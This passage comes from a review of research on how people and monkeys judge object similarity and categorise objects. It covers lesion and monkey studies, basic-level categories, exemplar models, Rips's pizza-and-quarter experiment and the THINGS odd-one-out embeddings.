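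The patients probably mix up things with related meanings because their knowledge becomes blurred before it disappears. They may still know that the object has something to do with hair when they can no longer say what it does, and they can still see that it isn't a gun. If they had lost their knowledge completely and had only their eyes to rely on, they should mix up things that look alike. The pattern agrees with the scans, in which the temporal pole reflected meaning and not looks.

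By contrast, patients with damage further back on the inner side of the temporal lobe, in an area that includes the perirhinal cortex, have particular trouble telling apart objects that look alike. They also typically lose more knowledge about living things than about non-living ones. Both problems make sense if the perirhinal cortex helps to distinguish things that share many features, as animals do. Together, the two groups of patients are good evidence that the brain processes appearance and meaning in partly different tissue, though lesions are rarely confined to a single region.

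### Judgments that go beyond visual cortex

Martin and colleagues had people think about objects they could not see, whereas Mur and colleagues used photographs and tested how well activity in the inferior temporal cortex predicts how people arrange them by similarity. Activity there predicted the judgments better than activity in early visual cortex or a range of computer models available at the time. It also predicted some finer distinctions, such as which faces people placed close together.

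The judgments and the brain activity nevertheless reflected different categories most strongly. Mur and colleagues fitted a model with four divisions (animate and inanimate, faces and bodies, humans and other animals, natural and artificial) and measured how much each contributed. They first added noise to the judgments, which were the cleaner data, to make the comparison fair. The animate–inanimate and face–body divisions explained more of the pattern in the brain activity than in the judgments, while the reverse was true of the other two.

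The researchers also had recordings from the same region in two monkeys. The groupings of the photographs in human inferior temporal cortex were more like those in monkey cortex than like the ones people made by hand. Mur and colleagues suggest that this region evolved to detect differences that matter to all primates, such as whether something is alive, and that other brain systems add distinctions that matter to people in particular.

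That is plausible, but judgments can draw on more than one visual region represents and still depend on appearance. The photographs did not separate appearance from meaning. Natural and artificial objects also differ in their edges and corners, and human bodies look different from dogs' bodies. Participants may have given more weight to visible differences that the inferior temporal cortex represents only weakly. The results show that people's judgments contain structure that this region lacks, but not how much of that structure is conceptual.

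### What monkeys can tell from looks

Monkeys have eyes and visual cortex much like ours, but no language and little contact with human culture. If they group objects as people do, neither language nor culture is necessary for that grouping.

*Evolutionary Constraints on Human Object Perception* (2017) tested this with pictures of animals. Similarity scores based on people's conceptual judgments predicted how well monkeys told the pictures apart, although the monkeys had no experience with the animals shown. Simple visual similarity alone could not explain either species' performance. The study concluded that monkeys and people share a basic sense of object similarity that does not depend on formal knowledge or culture.

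Another interpretation is that the human scores were never purely conceptual. Appearance and kind go together most closely for animals, and ruling out simple visual features does not rule out complex ones, such as overall body shape. A monkey could treat a horse and a donkey as similar without knowing anything about either. The study does show that the scores people give by thinking about meaning can agree with what a monkey gets from vision.

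*Do monkeys see the way we do?* measured visual similarity more directly. Three macaques and a group of people had to touch the one item that differed in a display of otherwise identical items. This task doesn't require knowing what the objects are for. The more alike two objects look, the longer the search takes, so the researchers used 1 divided by the search time as a measure of difference. A search of 2 seconds, for example, gives 0.5.

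When the pictures showed animals and inanimate objects, the two species' scores correlated at 0.83, and both species found the animals similar to one another. This fits the evidence from the visual anagrams that animacy affects how quickly people find things. But the test used only eight objects (28 pairs), and a reviewer questioned how far the result would generalise.

The agreement broke down with large shapes built out of small ones, such as a circle made of diamonds.

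| What differed between the target and the rest | People | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large shape | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Only the small shapes | 0.82 | 0.88 |

(Scores are per second, and a higher score means that the two figures look more different.)

People noticed changes to the large shape more readily than changes to the small ones, while monkeys showed the reverse pattern. Across all 36 pairs, the two species' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09). When only the large shape changed, the monkeys found the target on 31% of trials, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the species remained when lines connected the small shapes, so the monkeys probably weren't just failing to join the parts together.

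Monkey and human vision therefore differ in ways that culture doesn't explain. Monkeys and people may disagree about how similar two objects are because the objects look different to them, rather than because people know more. The reviewer added that people practise visual tasks all their lives, so an untrained monkey may not be the fairest comparison.

Researchers also can't tell from search times what rule an animal has learned. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, explains how new examples can reveal this. Suppose a learner sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule might be birds against fish, pink against grey, or animals that fly against animals that swim. A penguin helps to separate these possibilities, because a learner that has picked up "bird" will put it with the flamingo, while one that has picked up "swims" will put it with the tuna. Martin and colleagues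 used the hairdryer in the same way, as a case where two explanations lead to different predictions.

In the experiments Wang discusses, monkeys learned to sort pictures into two groups and were then tested on new ones. They succeeded with many rules, including animate versus inanimate, but failed with categories defined by human culture. They behaved more like neural networks trained only on images than like people.

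This gives a rough idea of when vision is not enough to group objects. Categories such as "animal" have a typical appearance, so a monkey can extend them to new cases, but objects grouped by human custom may not look alike. For instance, a racket, a whistle and a pair of trainers are all sports equipment, but a monkey could not tell that from their shape or colour.

The failures do not prove that such categories need language, because a monkey that has never watched a tennis match lacks the experience as well as the words. People often see rackets and balls together, and Sadeghi and colleagues were able to group fruits, vehicles and clothes using only counts of which objects appeared in the same photographs. An animal that sees enough of human life may therefore be able to learn some of what we call cultural knowledge. Testing monkeys raised among people and their belongings would be a better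 way to find out whether language is also needed.

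## Do people sort objects into categories by appearance?

Appearance is a better guide to some categories, such as animals, than to others, such as sports equipment. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much people rely on it to sort objects.

Sorting objects into categories is also a different task from judging how similar they are. Categorising something means deciding what kind of thing it is, and that decision can be wrong. Someone who knows that a whale is a mammal may still find it more similar to a fish than to other mammals, so a result from one task doesn't automatically apply to the other.

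### Shape and the basic level

The same animal can be categorized as a poodle (the subordinate level), a dog (the basic level) or an animal (the superordinate level). Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that the basic level is special because it is the broadest level at which members still have a lot in common.

They asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of thing, with 20 students for each name. They kept the attributes that at least six students had given, and seven other students corrected the lists. For six of the nine groups of objects, the average numbers of shared attributes were:

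| Superordinate category | At that level | Basic level (e.g. chair) | Subordinate level (e.g. kitchen chair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

Most of the shared attributes appear at the basic level. The superordinate categories had only ten between them, and seven of those concerned use.

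The other three groups were trees, fish and birds. The students could list many attributes for fish but few extra ones for trout or salmon, so "fish" was the basic level for them. This partly reflects how much they knew. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts identified things in their own field as quickly at the subordinate level as at the basic level.

Rosch and colleagues also measured shape directly. They traced the outlines of 64 objects from four groups (clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture), scaled them to the same area and laid one over another. They divided the area that two outlines shared by the area they did not. For example, if two outlines of area 100 overlap by 80, each has 20 left over, and the score is 80/40 = 2. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects overlapped more with others in their basic category than with the rest of the superordinate category. A shirt, for instance,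 was closer in shape to other shirts than to shoes, socks and trousers. Overlap increased much less from the basic level to the subordinate level.

They then drew new outlines halfway between pairs of objects and asked 40 students to identify them. When both objects came from the same basic category, students named the category correctly for an average of 25 out of 32 outlines (78%). When the objects were of different kinds, such as a chair and a bed, students had to choose the superordinate category from eight options, and they did no better than chance unless they could recognise one of the original objects. Apparently, pieces of furniture don't share a typical shape the way chairs do.

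This is good evidence that shape is a reliable guide to basic categories, at least for objects shown at a standard size and from a standard angle. It doesn't show that people sort by shape, because members of a basic category are also used in similar ways, so sorting by use would produce much the same groups. When students described how they moved their bodies while using objects, they gave about 12 movements in common for a particular kind of furniture, such as chairs, and only one for furniture in general. Rosch and colleagues stressed that properties tend to occur together, so things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on.

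The students were also fastest at recognising objects by their basic names. They took 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed, say, a chair, compared with 591 for "furniture" and 659 for "living room chair". Rosch and colleagues suggested that people first recognise the basic category and then infer the broader one from it.

People don't always need to recognise a dog before they can tell that it is an animal. *The Role of Sensorimotor and Linguistic Distributional Information in Categorisation* (van Hoef, 2021) reviews studies in which people saw a picture only very briefly. They were faster and more accurate at deciding that it contained an animal than that it contained a dog or a bird. These results fit the evidence on animacy from the visual anagrams. Furniture is different because chairs, lamps and beds have no common look.

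### The shape bias in children's naming

Researchers can separate the effect of shape from that of use by showing people an object with no known use. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones did this in 1988 with children aged two and three and with adults. They showed each person a small U-shaped object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. Both children and adults tended to apply the name to objects of the same shape, even when these differed greatly in size or material. This tendency, known as the shape bias, was stronger in the three-year-olds than in the two-year-olds.

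The preference for shape was weaker when the experimenters asked for a match without using a name. The bias is therefore partly about what children expect names to refer to. Children may have learned that things with the same name usually have the same shape, which Rosch and colleagues found to be largely true of basic categories. The experiment shows that shape guides how children extend a new name, but not that shape dominates every judgment of similarity. It also gave them little else to go on, because nobody had told them what a dax was for. (Researchers later adapted the test to find out whether vision models rely on shape or texture.)

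### Sorting by similarity to known cases

Prototype theory is one account of how similarity could produce categories. It holds that people remember a summary of what the members of a category are usually like, and compare new objects with it. A robin is closer than an ostrich to the summary for birds, which explains why people recognise the robin as a bird more quickly.

Exemplar theory holds that people remember individual members instead. To decide whether an animal is a dog or a cat, they compare it with the dogs and cats they remember and add up the similarities. Stewart and Chater, in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, describe the standard model, which is due to Robert Nosofsky. For a new object x and two categories A and B:

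P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

Here S(A) is the sum of x's similarities to all remembered members of A, and S(B) is the same sum for B. P(A) is the probability that the person puts x in A. The similarities can come from the exponential distance formula.

In exemplar models, unlike prototype theory, a single unusual example can affect how someone categorises later ones. Someone who has seen one hairless cat may recognise the next by its resemblance to the first, even though both are far from the average cat. Exemplar models can also produce behaviour that looks rule-based. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, showed that one such model could explain many results that had led others to propose separate mental systems for rules and prototypes.

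Both accounts allow for similarities that aren't visual, since the dimensions could include where an object is found or what it is for. But Battleday and colleagues point out that researchers tested the models mostly on simple artificial figures. Such figures differ only in appearance, so the models' success shows that people can sort by visual similarity when they have nothing else to go on. These tests leave open how people sort real objects they know about.

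### The pizza and the coin

In 1989, the psychologist Lance Rips set out to show that categorisation does not depend on similarity. In one experiment, he told people about a round object halfway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. For example, if they thought the largest quarter was 1 inch across and the smallest pizza was 5 inches, the object was 3 inches across.

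*Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) reports that 69% of those asked about similarity chose the quarter, while 63% of those asked about category chose the pizza. The obvious explanation is that people know a government fixes the size of its coins, but anyone can make a small pizza.

An exemplar model gets the similarity judgment right but the category wrong. Suppose someone remembers four quarters, all 1 inch across, and four pizzas, 5, 8, 12 and 16 inches across, and that c in the distance formula is 0.5. The 3-inch object differs from each quarter by 2 inches, so its similarity to each is exp(−1), or 0.37, for a total of 1.47. Its similarities to the pizzas are 0.37, 0.08, 0.01 and almost 0, for a total of 0.46. The model therefore gives a probability of 1.47/(1.47 + 0.46), or 76%, that the object is a quarter.

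Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to repeat the result in 1994, using several pairs of categories like pizzas and quarters. When the description gave only the object's size, 67% of choices favoured the variable category (the pizza), but similarity judgments split evenly. This gap was smaller than in Rips's experiment. They then added a detail typical of the other category, such as a silver colour. With that detail, 77% of category choices and 74% of similarity judgments favoured the quarter. A silver disc 3 inches across is still the wrong size for a quarter, so most people had stopped applying the rule about size. Stewart and Chater add that Smith and Sloman found the gap only when people had to justify their category choices in words.

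Stewart and Chater ran a version without text, showing 64 students circles that each had a dot somewhere on the edge. The dots' positions were close together across the circles in one category and more spread out in the other. The test circle's dot was exactly halfway between the nearest dots of the two categories. When students saw the examples one at a time, they tended to put the test circle in the tightly bunched category, as an exemplar model predicts. The preference changed to the spread-out category when the difference in spread was more obvious. A dot that far out would be very unusual for the tight category but not for the other, and people may reason the same way about coins and pizzas.

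The dots have no use, usual location or hidden nature, so these students were sorting entirely by what they could see. People can therefore sort objects by appearance without sorting them by similarity.

Thibaut and Dupont found an even clearer split with invented shapes. Each shape had four legs, arranged as one leg and a group of three in category A and as two pairs in category B. Many shapes in A also had a mushroom-like top, and many in B had an angular one, but only the legs determined the category. After training, 22 students judged new shapes that had the legs of one category and the top of the other.

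Eleven of the students had never seen such a mixture in training. Ten of them sorted at least nine of the ten mixed shapes by their legs while judging them more similar to the category with the same top. Only two of the other eleven, whose training had included two mixed shapes, showed this pattern. This group also sorted the shapes by their legs, but their similarity judgments mostly followed the legs too.

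Rips took the split between category and similarity judgments to mean that categorisation and similarity are separate processes. Thibaut and Dupont suggested that people make the same kind of comparison in both tasks but sometimes use different features. Their results fit this well, since two conflicting examples were enough to bring most people's similarity judgments into line with their categories. On either view, we can't necessarily tell from a person's similarity judgments which features they would use to sort objects.

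### Animals that change their looks

Rips also told people about a bird-like creature that an accident with toxic waste had turned into something that looked and behaved like an insect. It later mated with one of its original kind and had normal, bird-like offspring. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), people rated the creature about 7.1 when asked which it was more typical of, but 4.5 when asked which it was more likely to be. They seemed to think it was still a bird even though it looked like an insect.

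Frank Keil found something similar in children, also in 1989. Older children said that a horse painted with stripes to look like a zebra was still a horse, while younger ones tended to go by its looks. The older children evidently thought that something other than appearance determined an animal's kind. With artefacts, however, children of all ages generally agreed that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder. Its appearance and use had both changed, so the children could have based their answer on either.

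Many psychologists concluded that people believe in essences, hidden properties that animals inherit and that make them what they are. Braisby, Franks and Hampton argued in *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation* that neither Keil's nor Rips's studies had tested this view exhaustively. The average rating of 4.5 is also weak evidence for it, because a rating so near the scale's midpoint of 5.5 could mean that people were unsure, or that some firmly chose "bird" and others "insect".

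Later experiments with the same kind of story found large differences between people. Ratings of typicality and category membership differed when each person gave both, but not when separate groups gave them. Without the information about offspring, most people categorised the animal by its appearance and behaviour. Even with that information, only a minority consistently kept the animal in its original category.

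These people may have been judging by more than looks. Toxic waste acts inside the body, so someone who hears that it made a creature look and act like an insect may assume that its organs changed too. Painted stripes give no reason to assume this, which may be why Keil's older children were so firm that the painted horse was still a horse.

In *Similarity and Categorization*, Hampton told participants about an animal born to two zebras that was fed an experimental diet and grew up to look and behave just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra, although its parentage would make it one both in biology and under the view that animals have essences. Most participants gave more weight to the animal's looks and behaviour than to its ancestry.

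The similarity ratings in Rips's study also depended on the question. Robert Goldstone reused the stories but asked which species the animal was more like, taking all the available information into account. Similarity and category judgments then no longer differed, because people now considered the animal's offspring, which they had left out of the original similarity ratings.

### What children infer from a category

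In 1986, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman studied what four-year-olds would infer about an animal when its category and its appearance suggested different answers. In one set of pictures, children saw a tropical fish and a dolphin, and learned that the fish breathed underwater while the dolphin came up for air. They then saw a shark, which looked more like the dolphin but which the experimenter called a fish. When asked how the shark breathed, children tended to say it breathed like the fish. Over all the sets, they answered according to category about two-thirds of the time.

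The result shows that children as young as four can base an inference on something other than appearance. The experimenter told them that the shark was a fish, so the result doesn't show how they would have categorised it themselves. Vladimir Sloutsky has argued that young children treat a shared name as another feature that two objects have in common, like a shared colour. On this view, the shark was more similar to the fish overall because they shared a name.

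In 2007, Vladimir Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher taught four- and five-year-olds a new category of bug-like creatures. Membership depended on how the numbers of two small body parts compared, so creatures that looked very alike could belong to different categories. The children learned to sort by this rule. But when they had to guess which creatures shared a hidden property, they went by overall appearance and ignored the category.

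This is good evidence that a child can know an object's category without using it to predict anything else, but weaker evidence about familiar kinds. Children know that fish share many things besides their name, but they had no reason to expect creatures with the same ratio of body parts to be alike inside. An adult might reasonably ignore such a category too. Together, the two experiments suggest that young children use categories for inference when they have some reason to think the members are alike in unseen ways, and otherwise rely on appearance.

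### Theories behind categories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity could not explain why people have the categories they do. Any two things are alike in countless ways, as Goodman had said, and Murphy and Medin proposed that people use their theories about the world to pick out the likenesses that matter. In their best-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, and onlookers conclude that he is drunk. They conclude this because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though he doesn't resemble a stored picture of drunk people, since few drunk people are in swimming pools.

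Hampton compares the difference between the two views to progress in medicine. Doctors often begin with a syndrome, a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, and diagnose it in patients whose symptoms resemble those of other patients. If researchers find that an infection causes the symptoms, doctors can test for it, and a patient with unusual symptoms may still have the disease. Murphy and Medin thought ordinary categories were more like diseases than syndromes. In their view, people put an object in a category because the category explains what they observe.

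Hampton accepts that appearance alone can't explain how people categorize objects, but thinks similarity still can if it includes more than appearance. A whale resembles other mammals in its lungs, warm blood and brain, and people can notice this without a theory of evolution. He calls this "deep" similarity, as opposed to the "surface" similarity of appearance.

If any shared property counts as similarity, every category consists of similar things, and the claim that people sort by similarity can never be wrong. Hampton recognises this and says that similarity must mean more than sharing the property that defines the category. For example, all triangles have three sides, but explaining why they are triangles doesn't require a theory of similarity.

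He also offers evidence that people do not reason about everyday categories from clear-cut definitions or theories. In one of his studies, people agreed that school furniture is furniture and that a blackboard is school furniture, but denied that a blackboard is furniture. In another, 80% of one group said tree houses were buildings, while everyone in a second group said they were dwellings that are not buildings. These answers make more sense if people judge how closely a thing resembles a typical example, using features that change with the question, than if they apply fixed criteria.

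Hampton then checked how closely category decisions followed typicality in ordinary cases. He used earlier data on 17 categories, with about 30 items for each. One group of people had rated how typical each item was of the category, and another had said whether it belonged. For sports, the more typical an item was, the more people counted it as a member, with almost no exceptions, but there were many exceptions for fish.

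Technical knowledge explained some of the exceptions. People were less likely to accept an item than its typicality predicted if it only seemed to belong to the category, as a whale seems to be a fish, and more likely if it belonged only in a technical sense, as a tomato is a fruit. This knowledge affected judgements about animals but not artefacts, presumably because biology has an official classification of animals and there is no equivalent for furniture. Cases like Rips's are therefore real but unusual. However, typicality doesn't depend only on appearance, so the close match for sports is weak evidence that people sort by appearance.

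### Categories based on use, goals and place

If no science defines what counts as a boat or a chair, people might decide by how the object is used. Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson tested this in 1992 by describing unusual objects to people. Some had the normal use of a familiar artefact but a strange form, such as a rubber sphere pulled by dolphins that carried people over water as a boat does. People often refused to call these objects by the familiar name. They often did accept the name for objects that had the normal form but a different use.

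Having the usual function was therefore not enough to make something a boat, and not always necessary. Hampton had the same difficulty when he tried to set an artefact's intended function against its appearance, using examples such as an umbrella-like device for keeping off acorns and twigs at picnics. He found that appearance kept influencing people's decisions even when the function should have settled them.

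These studies tested what people are willing to call an object, and names may depend more on form than other judgments do. Someone who refuses to call the rubber sphere a boat could still judge its function to be very similar to a boat's. The unusual descriptions also changed many things at once, so it is hard to say how much shape matters in ordinary cases, where an object's form and function match.

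People can make categories from use alone. Lawrence Barsalou studied such categories in 1983, including things to take on a camping trip and things to save from a burning house. A child, a photograph album and a passport all belong in the second category, though they do not look alike and are different kinds of things. Barsalou called these categories ad hoc because people often invent them for a particular purpose.

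Ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, have better and worse examples, just as the category of birds does. A photograph album is a better example than a saucepan because it is harder to replace. Hampton notes that how good an example is in such a category has no apparent connection with how similar it is to the other members, apart from serving the same goal. Having better and worse examples therefore doesn't prove that people formed a category by similarity. Ad hoc categories show that people can group objects by any use that matters to them, but not that people would call a passport and a child similar without a fire in mind.

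People can also group objects into a category because they belong in the same place. Psychologists had often regarded thematic grouping, such as putting a cake with candles, as something that children grow out of. In 2001, Emilie Lin and Gregory Murphy reported ten experiments in which adults also found such groupings meaningful. Many chose an object that belonged in the same scene over one of the same kind, and thematic relations also affected some of their inferences.

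Adults did not always prefer thematic groups. Their choices depended on the objects and on how the experimenters asked the question, and people choose a strong link, such as the one between cake and candles, more often than a weak one. The experiments show that adults are willing to group things by scene, but not that they find those things similar. A person may put candles with cake because both belong at a birthday party, and still say that a candle is more like a torch than a cake.

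## Which similarity do people use when given no instruction?

In most tasks that supply human data for training vision models, people are not told which type of similarity to judge. When the objects are varied, people group them mostly by what they know about them, especially what kind of object each one is. They rely more on appearance when the objects are all of the same kind or of no recognisable kind.

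### The THINGS judgments

THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object that people can picture and name, such as dog, car, spaghetti and foot. The published set contains about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of these objects.

The objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover less than 0.5% of them. Each pair of objects appears about eight times on average, usually with a different third object each time. Eight answers are too few to score a pair reliably, so researchers fit an embedding to all the choices together, which lets them estimate a pair's similarity from people's choices about other pairs.

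Martin Hebart and colleagues published an embedding with 49 dimensions in 2020, based on 1.46 million choices. According to *From fluffy to valuable*, by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, they were looking for the smallest set of understandable properties that could describe every object. A later analysis of the full set of choices found 66 dimensions. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found 68 in the same choices with a different fitting method. The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data and the method, so it can't be taken as the number of properties in the mind.

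### How choices become dimensions

The method of Mahner and colleagues works roughly as follows.

1. Give every object a list of 150 random numbers, one for each possible dimension. No number may be below zero.
2. Take a triplet that someone has judged, and calculate the dot product of each of its three pairs. Turn these into probabilities with the formula below.
3. Adjust the numbers so that the person's actual choice becomes more probable. Repeat this over all the choices.
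4. While doing so, push the numbers towards zero, so that a number stays large only if it improves the predictions enough.
5. Drop any dimension on which fewer than five objects score clearly above zero.

The probability that someone pairs objects i and j and leaves out k is:

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for object i. Suppose the fitting has produced these (invented) numbers:

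| Object | Yellow | Round | Food | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The dot product is 3.25 for the lemon and banana, 1.5 for the lemon and ball, and 1 for the ball and banana. The formula predicts that people leave out the ball 78% of the time, the banana 14% and the lemon 8%. Without the "food" dimension, it would predict 27% for the ball. Removing "yellow" would not change the predictions, because all three objects are equally yellow, and a property they share equally cannot affect the choice, however much it matters in general.

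Steps 1 and 4 make the embedding non-negative and sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are at or near zero. Both features make the embedding easier to interpret. A lemon, for example, has a few properties and scores zero on dimensions such as "vehicle". Because no number is negative, one dimension cannot cancel out another, and a higher score always means more of some property.

The fitted embedding predicts people's judgments well. Mahner and colleagues tested it on 48 objects for which people had judged every combination, and it accounted for 91% of the variation that any model could explain given the noise. However, it describes the judgments of a group rather than those of any individual.

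### Visual and conceptual dimensions

The fitting produces only numbers, so people have to name each dimension by looking at the photographs that score highest on it. Some dimensions describe how an object looks, such as its roundness, elongation, flatness, shininess or colour. Others describe what kind of thing it is, such as an animal, vehicle or plant. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (Kim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) also mentions associations with value, heat and disgust, and dimensions related to place, such as the outdoors and the bathroom. An earlier analysis of the same 1,854 objects, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), also found dimensions for function.

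To see which type is more common, Mahner and colleagues had two experts from their laboratory rate each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear. The experts did not know whether a dimension came from people or from a vision model. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated among the 68 human ones. Only a small number were mixed, and five (7%) were unclear. (The models' dimensions were more visual.)

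Counting dimensions does not show how much each one affects people's choices. The researchers therefore deleted dimensions one at a time, as with "food" in the example, and measured how much the predicted choice changed. Across 10 million random triplets, the dimension that mattered most was usually semantic, and semantic dimensions led visual ones by a larger margin than in the count.

The task may exaggerate that lead because each choice is all or nothing. In the earlier lemon example, a person who gave knowledge only 30% of the weight still left out the ball.

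The ratings also may not reflect why people grouped the objects as they did. A rater who sees that a dimension's top photographs all show animals will call it semantic, but people may have grouped the animals by their legs, fur and curved outlines. Mahner and colleagues checked the ratings against a word embedding trained only on text. It predicted the semantic dimensions better than the visual ones, and separated the two types with up to 90% accuracy. This suggests that the raters were not simply biased, but the embedding would predict an "animal" dimension just as well if people had grouped the animals by body shape. The objects in THINGS are a broad sample of nameable things and were not chosen to separate looks from meaning, as the forty used by Martin and colleagues were.

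### Categories predict judgments better than visible features

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) compared appearance and category more directly. They reused data from Mur and colleagues, whose participants had arranged 92 pictures of people, animals, and natural and artificial objects without being told which properties to consider. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 participants said they had arranged the pictures by category, and most said they had used shape and colour within each category.

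Another 15 people listed the visible features of each picture (its parts, colours, textures and contours) and the categories it belonged to. A further 14 checked which labels applied to which pictures. The researchers merged labels that nearly always went together, which left 120 features and 114 categories. They found the label weights that best reproduced the judgments for 84 of the pictures, then used those weights to predict the judgments for the other eight. They repeated this with different sets of eight until they had a prediction for every pair.

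They also made predictions from each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The category labels did better than any layer of either network and came close to the noise ceiling. The networks' last layers did better than most of the visible features. Adding the category labels to a network layer did not improve on the labels alone, so the layers apparently contained no useful information that the labels lacked.

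Basic and superordinate category labels, such as "face" and "living", predicted the judgments, but subordinate labels such as "great dane" did not, presumably because hardly any two of the 92 pictures shared one.

The comparison put visual features at some disadvantage, because a yes-or-no label such as "curved" captures little of an object's actual shape. AlexNet's last layer was computed from the pixels alone and still outperformed every set of feature labels, so the pictures must have contained relevant visible information that the labels missed. Both networks are more than ten years old, so the result is better evidence about people than about current vision models. But it matches the participants' own account of what they did.

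### Objects from the same room

Being the same kind of thing is only one part of conceptual similarity. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, Turini and Võ (2022) tested whether people also group objects by where they belong. They chose 45 household objects, nine from each of five rooms: bathroom, bedroom, kitchen, living room and home office. One group of 43 people judged grey-scale pictures of the objects, and another 43 judged their German names. Each group covered all 14,190 possible triplets, and neither received a definition of similarity.

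People treated two objects from the same room as more similar than two from different rooms. Within a room, they also treated objects from the same cluster, such as the things around a sink, as more similar. Sharing a cluster had a much smaller effect than sharing a room (0.27 against 1.08 in the statistical model). Pairs that often appeared together in a separate set of 3,499 photographs also had higher similarity scores.

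These effects remained after Turini and Võ allowed for how similar the pictures were in AlexNet's representations and how similar the words were in German Wikipedia text, so visual similarity is unlikely to explain them. The effect of sharing a room was stronger for pictures than for words, which is perhaps surprising because only pictures show what objects look like. Seeing an object may bring its usual surroundings to mind more readily than reading its name.

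The choice of objects probably made place more important. All 45 were household items, so people could not separate animals from vehicles or food from tools. Things in the same room also tend to have related uses. For example, a toothbrush and toothpaste are both kept in the bathroom and are used together to clean teeth.

### Mixed objects and objects of one kind

Category can guide a choice only when the objects differ in category. THINGS has 27 broad categories, including animals, food and furniture. If the categories were equal in size and covered every object, 89% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories, 11% would contain exactly two from the same category, and only about 0.1% would contain all three from the same category. The choices therefore provide little evidence about how people compare three pieces of furniture, and none about how they compare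 two dogs, because the task used one photograph for each kind of object.

Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, did include many examples of each kind. They showed 85 people line drawings of birds, dogs, cars and chairs, 128 in all. In each trial, people chose which of two drawings was more similar to a third, using any criterion they liked. The researchers used these choices to arrange the drawings in a two-dimensional space, then measured how much of the arrangement various properties could explain.

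| Property | Variation explained, all drawings | Variation explained within a category |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 91% | 0% |
| Named parts | 80% | 28% |
| Coarse visual pattern | 22% | 50% |
| Fine visual detail | 17% | 34% |
| Overall shape, ignoring size and rotation | 16% | 23% |

The properties overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100. Parts explain a lot across all the drawings partly because they indicate the category (birds have wings and cars have wheels). Within a category, every drawing has the same label, so the label cannot explain any differences, and the coarse visual pattern explained the most.

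This matches what participants in the arrangement task said, which was that they used category first, then shape and colour. It also means a researcher can make people's judgments look more conceptual or more visual by choosing different objects. However, drawings have no colour and little texture, so appearance might count for more in photographs of the same objects.

In a second experiment, Mukherjee and Rogers used abstract shapes that depicted no recognisable object, so people could not rely on category. Features from vision models explained part of people's judgments that simpler visual measures did not. For the drawings of real objects, adding such features to the other properties had explained at most 1% more.

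Surface properties also matter when people judge the similarity of materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) collected 1.8 million judgments of triplets drawn from 600 photographs of materials. The embedding fitted to these judgments had 36 dimensions, including ones for surface and texture properties such as "green" and "repetitive".

### What happens when researchers give instructions

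To test whether the wording of the odd-one-out task matters, Mahner and colleagues asked one group of people to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole image, using 300 triplets from THINGS. Answers agreed about as well between the two groups (0.872) as within the object group (0.874). But the instructions concerned whether to consider the background. The researchers told neither group to judge by looks or by meaning, so the result does not show whether such an instruction would change people's answers.

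Kim and colleagues did give instructions of that kind. Their 695 students judged 190 objects from THINGS, some as pictures and others as words. Each student had one of three tasks:

- **Looks:** select the two items most similar in appearance, considering size, colour and shape.
- **Use:** select the two most conceptually similar, considering what people use them for and how they interact with them.
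- **Place:** select the two that someone would be most likely to find together.

The researchers also worked through examples to stop students from mixing up the tasks. For a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the correct answer in the place task was the chick and the tractor, since both could be on a farm. Choosing the parrot and the chick because both are birds was incorrect.

Within each task, judgments of pictures correlated strongly with judgments of words. On a map of the similarities among the six sets of judgments, the picture and word versions of each task lay close together. The instruction therefore seems to have mattered more than whether people saw the objects or read their names.

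Kim and colleagues had no group that judged the same objects without instructions. Adding one would show which of the three tasks produces choices most like the ones people make freely. This would be a better test than asking experts to label dimensions.

In one experiment, 19 people watched a rapid stream of photographs, looking out for a spot that turned red rather than comparing the objects. About 108 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, their brain activity began to match judgments of how similar the pictures looked. It began to match judgments of how similar the objects' uses were after about 160 milliseconds. The brain apparently processes both kinds of information quickly, even when the task requires neither.

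The place judgments matched brain activity too, but most of the match disappeared once the researchers controlled for the use judgments. This makes it more likely that the effect of shared rooms in Turini and Võ's experiment came partly from related uses.

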